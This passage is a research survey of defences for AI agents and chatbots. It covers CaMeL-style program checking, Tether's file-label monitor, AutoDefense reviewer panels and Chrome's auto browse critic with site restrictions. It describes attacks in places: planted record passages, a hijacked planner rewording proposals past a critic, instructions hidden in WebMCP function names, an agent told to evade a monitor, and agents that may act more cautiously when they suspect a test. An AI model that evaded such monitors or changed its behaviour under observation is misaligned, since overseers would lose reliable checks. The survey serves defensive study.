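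On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, ordinary CaMeL reduced utility by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and about 1 point. The fixed program seems to reduce utility less when the planner is better, but it's unclear from these runs whether the same is true of policies.

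### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL writes its whole program before acting, so other software can inspect the program before it runs. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a diagram of possible steps. A *model checker* then searches every path through the diagram for any that break written rules. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends a description of the path to the privileged model and requests a revised program.

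Some of these rules require actions. One requires an agent on a company's security team to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A CaMeL policy function can't enforce this rule because it runs only when the agent calls a tool, and the agent breaks the rule by not making a call.

CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately faulty programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters. CaMeLoT could also fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts that aren't available in advance, such as who can read a shared file at the moment of the call.

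To address the leaks in the label tracking, Garby and colleagues designed a new language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes labels on. They proved in Lean that secret values can't affect public results, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs with GPT-5.2 and full enforcement, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

Part of Randori's advantage comes from endorsement. Before the agent reads any outside data, its program can declare that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as the account number in a bill, which lets Randori pay the bill in AgentDojo. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of 48 ordinary runs with endorsement and 26 without it, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on. Endorsement therefore explains less than half of the gap. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both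 times by replacing the contents of a payment file with a malicious request. Without endorsement, Randori blocks that attack but can't pay the legitimate bill either. The proof doesn't establish which bills are trustworthy.

### Tether: labels that follow a file

CaMeL needs tools with known effects. A coding agent often works through a shell, a single tool that runs any command, and the text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe an agent that may read a company's sensitive server inventory and may upload status reports to an outside site, but must not upload the inventory. It runs three commands:

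| Command | Label on the report before the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that looked only at the command would have to treat them alike. Tether's rule instead requires the uploaded file to be labeled Public. If the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, each copy is also labeled Sensitive. Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar for rules about earlier tool calls, keeps a log of events but doesn't label files. Sistla and colleagues say its rules can therefore track data only through a fixed number of copies.

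When a command prints the inventory instead of copying it, the text enters the agent's context window, and the agent could retype it into any later file or request. Tether therefore labels the context as well. Under a fuller version of the upload rule, an agent that has read the inventory can't upload even a public report unless the policy lists the destination as approved.

Tether tracks labels but doesn't keep totals, so it couldn't enforce the shop's daily refund limit. Sistla and colleagues mention counting actions as a possible extension.

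### Finding out what a command does

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the real file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds any network requests. Tether translates this activity into simple actions such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Giving a harmful script an innocent name doesn't help it pass, because Tether checks the actions the script attempted.

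The operating system's records don't show how a program used the data it read, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the first file's data went into the second. This avoids missing a flow but causes false alarms. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. These proofs cover action sequences of any length, whereas Cedar's solver checks one request at a time.

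The proofs assume that the actions have been translated correctly. To test the translation, the team generated random sequences of file operations and also told an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version. After the team fixed the gaps it exposed, the rate fell to zero, although the test excluded kinds of command that Tether doesn't model.

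### Tether on recorded coding sessions

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In both, an agent does ordinary technical work and, in some sessions, also pursues a harmful side task. They used Claude Code's auto mode, a critic that reviews commands before they run, as the comparison.

| Check | Miss rate (344 harmful sessions) | False-positive rate (1,590 harmless sessions) |
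|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 0% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 10.8% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and applied the list of permitted sites inconsistently. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected system files that the task hadn't requested, some of them side effects of installing software. When attacks are rare, most of the sessions stopped can be harmless even if the false-alarm rate is low. With one harmful session in every 1,000, Tether would stop that session and about 47 harmless ones.

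Tether's result of zero has two caveats. Sistla and colleagues refined the shared rules by running drafts on benchmark sessions, so the policy may be fitted to the test. They also used each task's description to set its labels and permitted sites, which an ordinary user would have to do or delegate.

The table also includes only sessions in which Tether can model every action. This excludes sessions with database queries or with processes that keep running in the background after a command finishes. Tether can detect and block those operations, but it can't yet tell harmless ones from harmful ones. Its handling of encrypted web traffic is also limited, because the prototype can decrypt only requests to the simulated sites in the experiments.

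By Sistla and colleagues' count, 28 per cent of the sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22 per cent of those in LinuxArena would require a model to judge the content. For instance, an agent that sabotages code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about labels or destinations. The team suggests adding a trusted model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

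## AutoDefense: several models reviewing a chatbot's answer

Tether leaves some decisions to a model's judgement, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is sabotage. With a chatbot, almost every decision requires this kind of judgement. A jailbroken chatbot can produce forbidden text without a tool call, so a rule has no address or file label to check. Developers can instead have a critic read each answer before the user sees it.

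AutoDefense, a research system from 2024, splits the review of a chatbot's answer among up to three models. It cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 56 to 8 per cent, but a single reviewer achieved nearly all of that reduction. When two other researchers repeated the experiment in 2025, adding reviewers let more harmful answers through.

### From self-critique to panels

*Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early use of critique in training. A model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers train a model on the revisions. The revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first. The method spared people from labelling harmful answers, but it didn't check the finished model's answers.

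In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) used a fixed question to have a fresh copy of a model judge whether a finished answer was harmful, without showing it the user's prompt. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as critics on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. When the question came after the answer, both critics caught at least 98 per cent of the harmful answers, but Llama 2 also flagged 9 per cent of its own harmless answers and 38 per cent of GPT-3.5's. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42 and 80 per cent of these harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

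Phute and colleagues concluded that the method cut attack success to almost zero, but their test was small, and they hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit, which makes them easier to catch. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) criticises the earlier evaluation for not testing attacked inputs thoroughly enough. It reports that self-evaluation held up better than Llama Guard, a model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, but concedes that attacks on the evaluator exist.

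Later systems use several models, and their designs differ in who reviews the answer and whether the reviewers respond to each other:

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-critique | The model that wrote the answer reviews it and may revise it |
| Separate critic | A new call, to the same model or another, reviews the finished answer |
| Panel with roles | Several calls each do one part of the review, and the last one decides |
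| Debate | Several models give their views, read the others' and revise, until they agree or vote |

Despite its name, LLM Self Defense uses a separate critic, because the critic is a fresh copy of the model with no access to the conversation that misled the first copy. AutoDefense uses a panel of reviewers that each respond once, in a fixed order. They don't debate, although the paper cites research in which debate improved models' reasoning.

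### How AutoDefense reviews an answer

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, call each reviewer an agent, although none of them acts on anything outside the review. Suppose a user has jailbroken a chatbot into explaining how to forge an identity document. The full version of AutoDefense handles the answer in five steps:

1. The software wraps the answer in a template that includes OpenAI's content policy.
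2. The first reviewer describes the intention behind the answer.
3. The second reviewer guesses which prompts could have produced it.
4. The third reviewer, the judge, uses both analyses to declare the answer valid or invalid.
5. The software shows the user a valid answer unchanged and replaces an invalid one with a fixed refusal.

A coordinator passes messages between the reviewers and starts each one when it is due to run. Each reviewer has its own instructions and a worked example, which aren't shared with the others. A two-reviewer version combines the second and third steps, and a one-reviewer version does the whole analysis in one response.

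Zeng and colleagues leave the user's prompt out of the review because a jailbreak that fooled the chatbot could also fool the reviewers. The answer mostly contains the subject matter rather than the instructions that usually make up a jailbreak. The second reviewer can use the answer to reconstruct a plain request, such as "How do I make a fake ID?" Zeng and colleagues expect that request to trigger the safety training that the jailbreak bypassed.

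This argument depends on the attacker being unable to influence the reviewers. But the prompt shapes the answer they review, so an attacker could try to make the chatbot word its answer in a way that misleads the reviewers. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

Ignoring the prompt also removes context. "Yes, that amount would be enough" is harmless if the question was about flour but dangerous if it was about poison, and the second reviewer can only guess which it was. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, 29.4 per cent of attacks succeeded when Llama Guard read only the answers, compared with 21.3 per cent when it also read the prompts.

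### Most of the gain came from one reviewer

In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with one jailbreak and 390 forbidden questions. AutoDefense's reviewers all ran on LLaMA-2-13B, a much smaller model.

| Check on GPT-3.5's answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 53.8% |
| LLM Self Defense | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard, with prompt and answer | 21.3% |
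| AutoDefense, one reviewer | 9.4% |
| AutoDefense, three reviewers | 8.0% |

A single reviewer reduced attack success by 46 percentage points, and adding two more reduced it by another 1.5. LLM Self Defense also uses a single critic but did worse, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to their step-by-step analysis. The three reviewers together still missed about one in seven of the harmful answers.

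AutoDefense uses a broad policy to decide what is harmful. In one case that Zeng and colleagues present as a success for the panel, a user asked which stocks to buy and GPT-3.5 named five large companies. A single reviewer accepted the answer, but the panel rejected it as unlicensed financial advice. Many users would consider that rejection a false positive.

Zeng and colleagues also tried nine models as reviewers and measured false positives on 1,000 ordinary answers. Results for five of them show how much the effect of extra reviewers varied:

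| Reviewing model | Attack success: one reviewer | Attack success: three | False positives: one reviewer | False positives: three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.4% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.9% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

Both error rates fell for only two of the nine models, LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-33B. For the other seven, the panel reduced one kind of error and increased the other. It may have done little more than make the check stricter or more lenient, which a developer might achieve by rewording the judge's instructions.

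The number of reviewers made almost no difference for two other chatbots, presumably with LLaMA-2-13B still reviewing. Attack success against Vicuna-13B was 5.2 per cent with one reviewer and 5.4 per cent with three. Against Mixtral, it was 10.3 per cent with one and 9.8 per cent with three, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Adding a different kind of reviewer had a clearer effect. The LLaMA-2-7B panel blocked 37.3 per cent of ordinary answers, so Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard as a fourth member to read the answer together with the reconstructed prompts. False positives fell to 6.8 per cent, but attack success rose from 3.1 to 11.1 per cent. The four-member panel stopped about as many attacks as a single LLaMA-2-7B reviewer, with well under half the false positives. A model with different training may therefore help in ways that more copies of the same model don't,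 though this is only one experiment.

### The replication: more reviewers, more misses

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in June 2025 with GPT-3.5 as both the chatbot and the reviewers. They used the original jailbreak and two others, BetterDan and JB, with 390 questions each. GPT-4.1 classified each answer as harmful or not, based on both the prompt and the answer. Without a defence, the original attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time, BetterDan 30 per cent and JB 55 per cent.

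| Attack | Reviewers | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 7 of 200 |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
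| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |

The share of harmful answers that got past review rose with each added reviewer under all three attacks. Under JB, a single reviewer missed 3 per cent of them and the full panel missed 65 per cent. Yet according to the paper's abstract, multi-agent systems improve resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives. Wit and Pang label ethical answers as "positive", so these false negatives are harmless answers that the check blocked.

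Every question in this test was forbidden, so a "harmless" answer is one where the jailbreak failed, and blocking it matters little to the user. The single reviewer's 73 per cent false-positive rate under BetterDan therefore can't be used to predict how often it would obstruct ordinary users. In the 2024 experiment, a single GPT-3.5 reviewer blocked 4.4 per cent of ordinary answers.

The single reviewer also had simpler instructions than the step-by-step version Zeng and colleagues describe. It had to give its verdict before explaining it, and its only worked example was an answer to reject, which may have made it strict. The test therefore varied the length of the analysis as well as the number of reviewers. Still, the 2024 figures for GPT-3.5 show a change in the same direction, with attack success almost doubling from one reviewer to three.

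Wit and Pang suspect that dividing the task kept the reviewers from considering the answer as a whole. Some of the JB answers contained both a refusal and harmful material, and the panels sometimes accepted them because of the refusal. The judge also depends on what earlier reviewers wrote, so it can treat an early mistake as evidence. In one case, the three-reviewer panel accepted an answer because its intention analysis had described the content as educational.

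Five of the six JB answers that the single reviewer missed also got past both larger panels, but at least some of those misses are debatable. One was a list of programming languages that malware authors use, which GPT-4.1 marked as harmful and every version of AutoDefense classified as factual. Wit and Pang also found errors in GPT-4.1's labels, including a list of pornography sites that it marked as acceptable although the content policy forbids it. Some of the measured miss rate therefore reflects differences in what the models classify as harmful.

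The review took about two seconds per answer. Wit and Pang defend the panel as a cheap alternative to GPT-4.1, which could cost ten times as much as GPT-3.5. They couldn't measure how well GPT-4.1 would do as the critic, because they used its labels as the standard for everything else. It is therefore unclear whether a developer should pay for three calls to a weak model or one call to a strong one.

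### Separating roles from extra computation

A panel divides the work among its reviewers, but it also does more work in total than a single reviewer. On the same hardware, AutoDefense took 2.8 seconds per answer with one LLaMA-2-13B reviewer, 5.5 with two and 7.0 with three. Zeng and colleagues explain that a single reviewer tends to skip steps in its reasoning. A panel could therefore do better simply because it reasons for longer, and a single reviewer might do as well if the software made it write out every step.

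An experiment could separate these effects by giving three versions of the check the same total amount of text to write:

- one reviewer that has to complete all three steps in full
- three identical reviewers that each judge the whole answer independently, followed by a majority vote
- AutoDefense's three roles

If the roles beat both alternatives, dividing the work helps. If the vote does equally well, the benefit probably comes from the extra computation.

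The experiment would also have to hold the false positive rate constant, because otherwise the strictest version would seem best at stopping attacks. Each version could return a harm score instead of a verdict. Researchers could then set a cut-off for each version so that it blocks 1 per cent of ordinary answers, and compare how many harmful answers each version misses. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wit and Pang ran such a test.

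Voting would help most if the reviewers made different mistakes. Copies of one model reading the same answer will often make the same mistakes, so a fourth version of the check should use three different models.

### A defence that remembers attacks

AutoDefense reviews each answer without learning from earlier ones. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) adds a memory of rules that starts empty and grows whenever an attack succeeds. The work is divided among four modules, all of them prompted models, but Hu and Hooi attribute the defense's performance to the memory rather than the number of modules.

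The first module reads the user's prompt, classifies its style of attack and retrieves up to two matching rules. The second decides whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright, and the third writes the response. The fourth scores the response for harm, and if the score indicates a successful attack, it writes a new rule against that style of attack. The rule leaves out the topic, so in one of the paper's examples, a rule learned from a request about exploiting software later blocked a request about firearms.

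The memory can help only after the first attack of a new kind has succeeded and the fourth module has detected that success. In a test on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, attacks arrived in batches of 20, and their success rate fell to near zero after the first batch. The test conditions favored the memory because each stream contained a single family of jailbreaks.

Across four jailbreak families and three models, no more than 3.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Hu and Hooi's defence, as judged by GPT-4o mini. In the same tests, between 3.3 and 18.3 per cent succeeded against AutoDefense. Freezing the memory in Hu and Hooi's defence raised attack success substantially on the two models where they tried it, so updating the memory matters in their design.

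A comparison in the paper's appendix makes the memory look less essential. AegisLLM, another multi-model defence, stores nothing between requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, it let through 1 to 4 per cent of attacks, depending on the jailbreak, compared with 0.4 to 3.5 per cent for the defence with memory.

The new defence needs about three times as many model calls as an unprotected chatbot and takes 43 per cent longer. It also refuses more harmless requests once it has learned from attacks. Its refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 9.6 per cent on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words (such as "kill a process"). Hu and Hooi attribute this to the classifier in the first module rather than the growth of the memory.

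That classifier reads the user's prompt, so an attacker can write text aimed at it. AutoDefense was designed to prevent this. Hu and Hooi say that the defence withstands an adaptive attack intended to avoid triggering its rules, but they don't report the attack's success rate.

### Specialists who all read the same record

Forged text can mislead a group of models even when they debate, although debate might be a better safeguard than a fixed panel because a model that spots a problem can persuade the others. In October, *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested systems in which several models play doctors and decide on a case together, while an attacker plants a passage in the patient's record. In the paper's example, a forged note about expert consensus changes the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance.

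Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems. MedAgents has models act as specialists and discuss each case until they agree. MDAgents gives a case to one model or to a team, depending on how complex the case is. The researchers compared both with a single model on 591 medical exam questions, adding one of eight passages each time. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into the wrong option the attacker had chosen. The last column shows the results with a separate check that the researchers designed.

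| System | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: with the separate check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| Single Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion helped somewhat in MedAgents, but the system still followed the attacker in more than a fifth of cases. With Llama, MDAgents did worse than a single model. Sakib and colleagues conclude that collaboration doesn't consistently protect against prompt injection.

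They trace this to the shared record. A group can outvote one mistaken member, but here every member reads the planted passage. Without tampering, the majority in MDAgents teams running on Llama was wrong in roughly 20 per cent of cases. The planted passage raised that share to nearly two-thirds, and the wrong majorities almost always chose the attacker's option.

The models were usually capable of rejecting the passage. When Sakib and colleagues took cases in which the attack had worked and asked the same model to check the passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the passage in 84 to 89 per cent of them. Their defence automates this check. The first model call labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a clinical judgement, and a second checks whether any judgement supports the system's decision. If so, a third call checks each judgement against the findings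 alone, the software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

This defence also uses several model calls, and for the Qwen systems two of the three steps run on the same model that made the original mistake. The calls succeed because each answers a narrow question and the planted text can't be used as evidence for its own claims. When Sakib and colleagues removed the labelling step, the expert-consensus attack's success rate rose from 10 per cent to between 33 and 40 per cent. A critic can also work without reading the untrusted text, as the one in Chrome's browsing agent does.

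The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it deletes some correct advice. On the exam questions, a true note pointing to the right answer raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89 to 98 per cent, but the defence lowered it to 93. On the hardest question set, the defence cut accuracy with a true note from 83 to 52 per cent. The checker keeps only what the model can confirm, so it is most likely to discard a specialist's note on subjects where the model is weakest.

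Sakib and colleagues also tested an attacker that could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers. With the defence in place, this attacker succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent of 100 cases, compared with 54 to 84 per cent without it. The defence treats the recorded findings as true, so it does not protect against a forged laboratory result.

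## Chrome's browsing agent: a separate critic combined with site restrictions

Auto browse is an agent in Google Chrome that clicks, types and moves between websites, using the accounts the user is logged in to. A critic reviews each action the agent proposes, and the browser restricts which sites the agent can use. Parker described this design in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported that the feature launched the next month for paying subscribers in the United States.

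The critic is partly inspired by CaMeL, but unlike CaMeL, Chrome doesn't fix the agent's program in advance. The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each action, reads web pages as it goes, and Parker accepts that this makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks, and the other layers limit what it can do if it is hijacked.

### Buying a T-shirt

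Google illustrates the design with a shopping task. Suppose a user asks for a plain white T-shirt, size medium, for under $30:

1. The planner proposes opening a clothing store's website. Chrome checks the address and whether the site is relevant to the task.
2. The planner reads the store's page, including reviews that anyone could have written. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the page for planted instructions.
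3. The planner proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to cart" under one of the shirts.
4. The *User Alignment Critic*, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action but not the page. It approves the action if it serves the user's goal and vetoes it otherwise.
5. Chrome carries out an approved action. After a veto, the critic gives the planner feedback so that it can try something else. If this keeps failing, the planner can return control to the user.
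6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

The critic's feedback probably helps a planner that hasn't been hijacked, as informative refusals did for the medical-records agent. But a hijacked planner can also use it to reword a harmful proposal. If the critic missed 5 per cent of harmful actions and the planner had three independent attempts, at least one would get through about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). The limit on repeated failures therefore matters for security as well as convenience.

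### Which sites the agent can use

Browsers have long enforced the *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one website from reading data on another. A site's *origin* is the protocol, host name and port in its web address. An agent can get around this policy without breaking any of the browser's rules. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that what an agent reads on one site stays in its history, and the agent may later type it into another site.

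Chrome restricts the agent with *Agent Origin Sets*, two lists of sites for each session. The agent may read content from *read-only* origins, and may read, click and type on *read-writable* ones. If the user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery store read-writable. An advertisement embedded in the recipe page usually comes from a different origin, so Chrome would not show it to the planner.

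A gating function decides which sites join the lists. When the planner tries to visit a new site, or a page sends the browser to one by itself, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. Like the critic, the gating function receives no untrusted web content. A model therefore decides which sites are on the lists, and the browser enforces part of that decision, for example by withholding the content of sites that are not on the readable list.

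Two other site checks are fixed rules. A web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. The agent also needs the user's confirmation before opening any site on Chrome's list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information.

| Layer | What it decides | Fixed rule or model's judgement |
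|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Whether an action serves the user's goal | Model |
| Gating function | Whether a site is relevant to the task | Model |
| Enforcement of the origin sets | Whether a site is on the right list | Fixed rule, for the part the browser enforces |
| Address check | Whether a model-written address is known and public | Fixed rule |
| Sensitive-site check | Whether a site is on Google's list | Fixed rule, then the user |
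| Confirmation of purchases, messages and similar actions | Whether an action is serious enough to ask about | Largely a model, then the user |
| Page classifier | Whether a page contains planted instructions | Model |

Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, and compares this check with Google's other safety classifiers. User confirmation is therefore a limited safeguard, because the agent must first recognize that an action needs it. The agent also needs confirmation to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly.

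### An injected purchase on an unrelated site

Suppose a review on the clothing store's page gets the planner to try to buy a gift card from another shop. The gating function should block that shop, since it has nothing to do with a T-shirt. If it doesn't, the critic can still veto the purchase, and the user may get a chance to refuse at the payment page.

The gating function and the critic are closely related models, so they may make the same mistakes. An attacker could also choose a more plausible site. For example, a fake clothing shop is relevant to a request for a T-shirt, so the gating function may have little reason to reject it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) says it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how robust that decision is to malicious input.

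The sets also allow data to move between the sites in them. If the user asks the agent to find a discount code in their webmail, the agent must read the mailbox and type into the store's site. A hijacked planner could paste a private email into a public review there. Both sites belong in the set, so only the critic, the page classifier or a confirmation could stop the leak.

Wang and colleagues built a stricter alternative, SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different origin. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, SOPGuard prevented every violation in the team's benchmark and increased running time by 2 to 6 per cent. It would also interrupt the user over the discount code, which Chrome's sets would allow without a prompt.

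### The wrong item on the right site

In this case, a review or a seller's listing causes the planner to add an overpriced shirt to the cart. The origin sets don't prevent this, because the site is allowed and the task requires a click on "Add to cart".

The critic's chance of catching the wrong shirt depends on what the metadata contains, and Parker doesn't list the fields. The critic can compare the shirt's price and description with the user's request if the metadata includes them. But if it shows only that the agent plans to click a button at this store, the critic can't tell the right shirt from the wrong one. Even full details wouldn't help much if the user had asked for "a nice T-shirt". The user can still notice the mistake before paying, though many people won't check an order that looks roughly right.

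In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that rules about origins are too coarse for this kind of attack. One shopping site can contain the store's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's private messages, and a click might follow a link or delete an account. They tested defences on 28 linked websites with 56 attacks, assuming that an attacker controls a model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. Between 53.2 and 73.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

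These rates measure how much damage SOPGuard's rules permit once the model is hijacked, not how often attackers hijack it. They can't be applied directly to Chrome, which has a critic and handles origins differently. But they do suggest that origin checks alone would miss many attacks, which the critic would then have to catch.

Zverev and colleagues propose SPIDES, a system that labels individual parts of a page and hides reviews from the planner by default. No attack succeeded against it, and it completed 67.1 to 86.1 per cent of harmless tasks. However, it requires trusted websites to mark which parts of their pages are untrusted or private, and Chrome can't make them do this. A request to buy the best-reviewed shirt would probably need the user's approval, because the reviews would influence the purchase.

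### Hostile text in the planner's proposal

Parker says that the critic's design ensures it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". An attacker could still poison it indirectly through the planner, which has read the page. An attacker who controls the planner can influence anything it writes, including a description of its own action.

A hijacked planner could describe the gift card as a step towards buying the T-shirt. It could also pass along an instruction for the critic to approve. In a similar case, CaMeL agents delegated work to one another, and a planted instruction reached a protected model inside another agent's request.

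The browser could fill in the metadata itself, using the site's address and the element the agent is about to click, instead of relying on the planner's description. That would stop the planner from misreporting the action, but the metadata could still contain hostile text, because websites write their own button labels and a seller could put such text in a product name. If the metadata leaves out all text from the page, the critic lacks the details it needs to notice that the agent chose the wrong shirt.

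WebMCP, a newer way for agents to use websites, may make it harder to keep web text from reaching the critic. It lets a site offer functions that an agent can call instead of clicking through a page. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Chrome's guidance warns that the names, descriptions and parameters of these functions can contain planted instructions. A critic's metadata would normally identify the function the agent is calling. If it included the name exactly as the site wrote it, web text would reach the critic even if the planner didn't pass it on.

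### What the critic loses by being isolated

Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. That job is simple when the request contains everything needed to judge the action. But if the user asks the agent to buy the shirt on their wish list and the planner proposes a striped shirt for $60, a critic that hasn't read the list can't tell whether it's the right one. The critic can approve any shirt, which could let an attacker change which one the agent buys, or it can reject purchases the user wanted.

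Google made a different choice for another product, the Gemini agent that runs on its cloud computers. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a checker called the Action Safety Agent, which compares the user's request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the next action. A checker with access to the earlier steps could detect that the agent had opened the wish list before choosing the shirt, or that it was making its tenth purchase in a row, which might look harmless by itself.

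Those steps may also contain text that an attacker influenced. Google doesn't explain how it filters them and gives no error rates for this checker, so its accounts don't show which design stops more attacks or blocks less legitimate work. Claude Code's auto mode, the critic that Tether was compared with, involves the same choice.

A developer could reduce the trade-off by giving the critic a few facts in fixed formats. A price passed as a number would let the critic enforce the $30 limit, and a number can't contain instructions. This wouldn't work for vaguer qualities, such as whether a shirt matches the one a friend recommended.

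### What has shipped and what outsiders found

Chrome's first release had a simpler form of origin gating that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explained that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic, the site limits and human approval again, and adds controls for businesses that prevent an employee's agent from accessing data the employee isn't authorized to see. The August post doesn't specify whether Chrome now tracks the read-only set.

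Neither post gives an attack success rate, a utility figure or the share of legitimate actions that the critic vetoes. Nothing in either post supports Berschadski's categorical claim that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, "the Critic vetoes the action instantly".

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents by hand in January and February 2026. Chrome with Gemini read embedded frames from other origins, which is consistent with a release that didn't yet restrict reading. In the most worrying case, a malicious advertisement gets the agent to steal data from the page around it. The researchers found that auto browse met the preconditions for this attack, but they had no working injection to complete it.

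They did try one simple test, telling the agent to do whatever the page instructed. Auto browse refused, which they attribute to the model's own guardrails. The test therefore provides little evidence about the critic, since the planner apparently never proposed a harmful action. A better test would start with a hijacked planner and measure how many harmful actions the critic approved.

The study also found that Gemini in Chrome used chat history across tabs. A false phone number from a phishing page could therefore later appear in an answer about the user's bank. An action critic would not stop this, because the harm is in the answer, not in an action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider Chrome with Gemini one of the more powerful and therefore riskier browser agents, and report that Google acknowledged their findings.

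In August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated successful attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they got Gemini in Chrome to delete computing instances on Amazon Web Services. The article doesn't specify what the user had asked for or which of Chrome's layers were active, so it's unclear whether the critic or the gating function failed. However, deleting a company's servers is consequential enough that it should trigger a confirmation.

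Chrome still did best of the five. The researchers couldn't get Gemini to interfere with local files, and they had difficulty sending it to a malicious address, though they eventually found a workaround. Google was the only company to patch every flaw the researchers reported. These were demonstrations by skilled attackers, and they provide no success rate to compare with other defences.

Google does measure attack success internally. Parker says automated tests attack the agent on isolated websites, and the results help engineers catch changes that weaken its defences. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a larger version of this setup, with thousands of simulated websites behind real-looking addresses. The realism matters because an agent that suspects a test and behaves more cautiously would make the defences look stronger than they are. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated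 internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's engineers originally selected each attack through a parameter in the page's address, and that models often noticed it.

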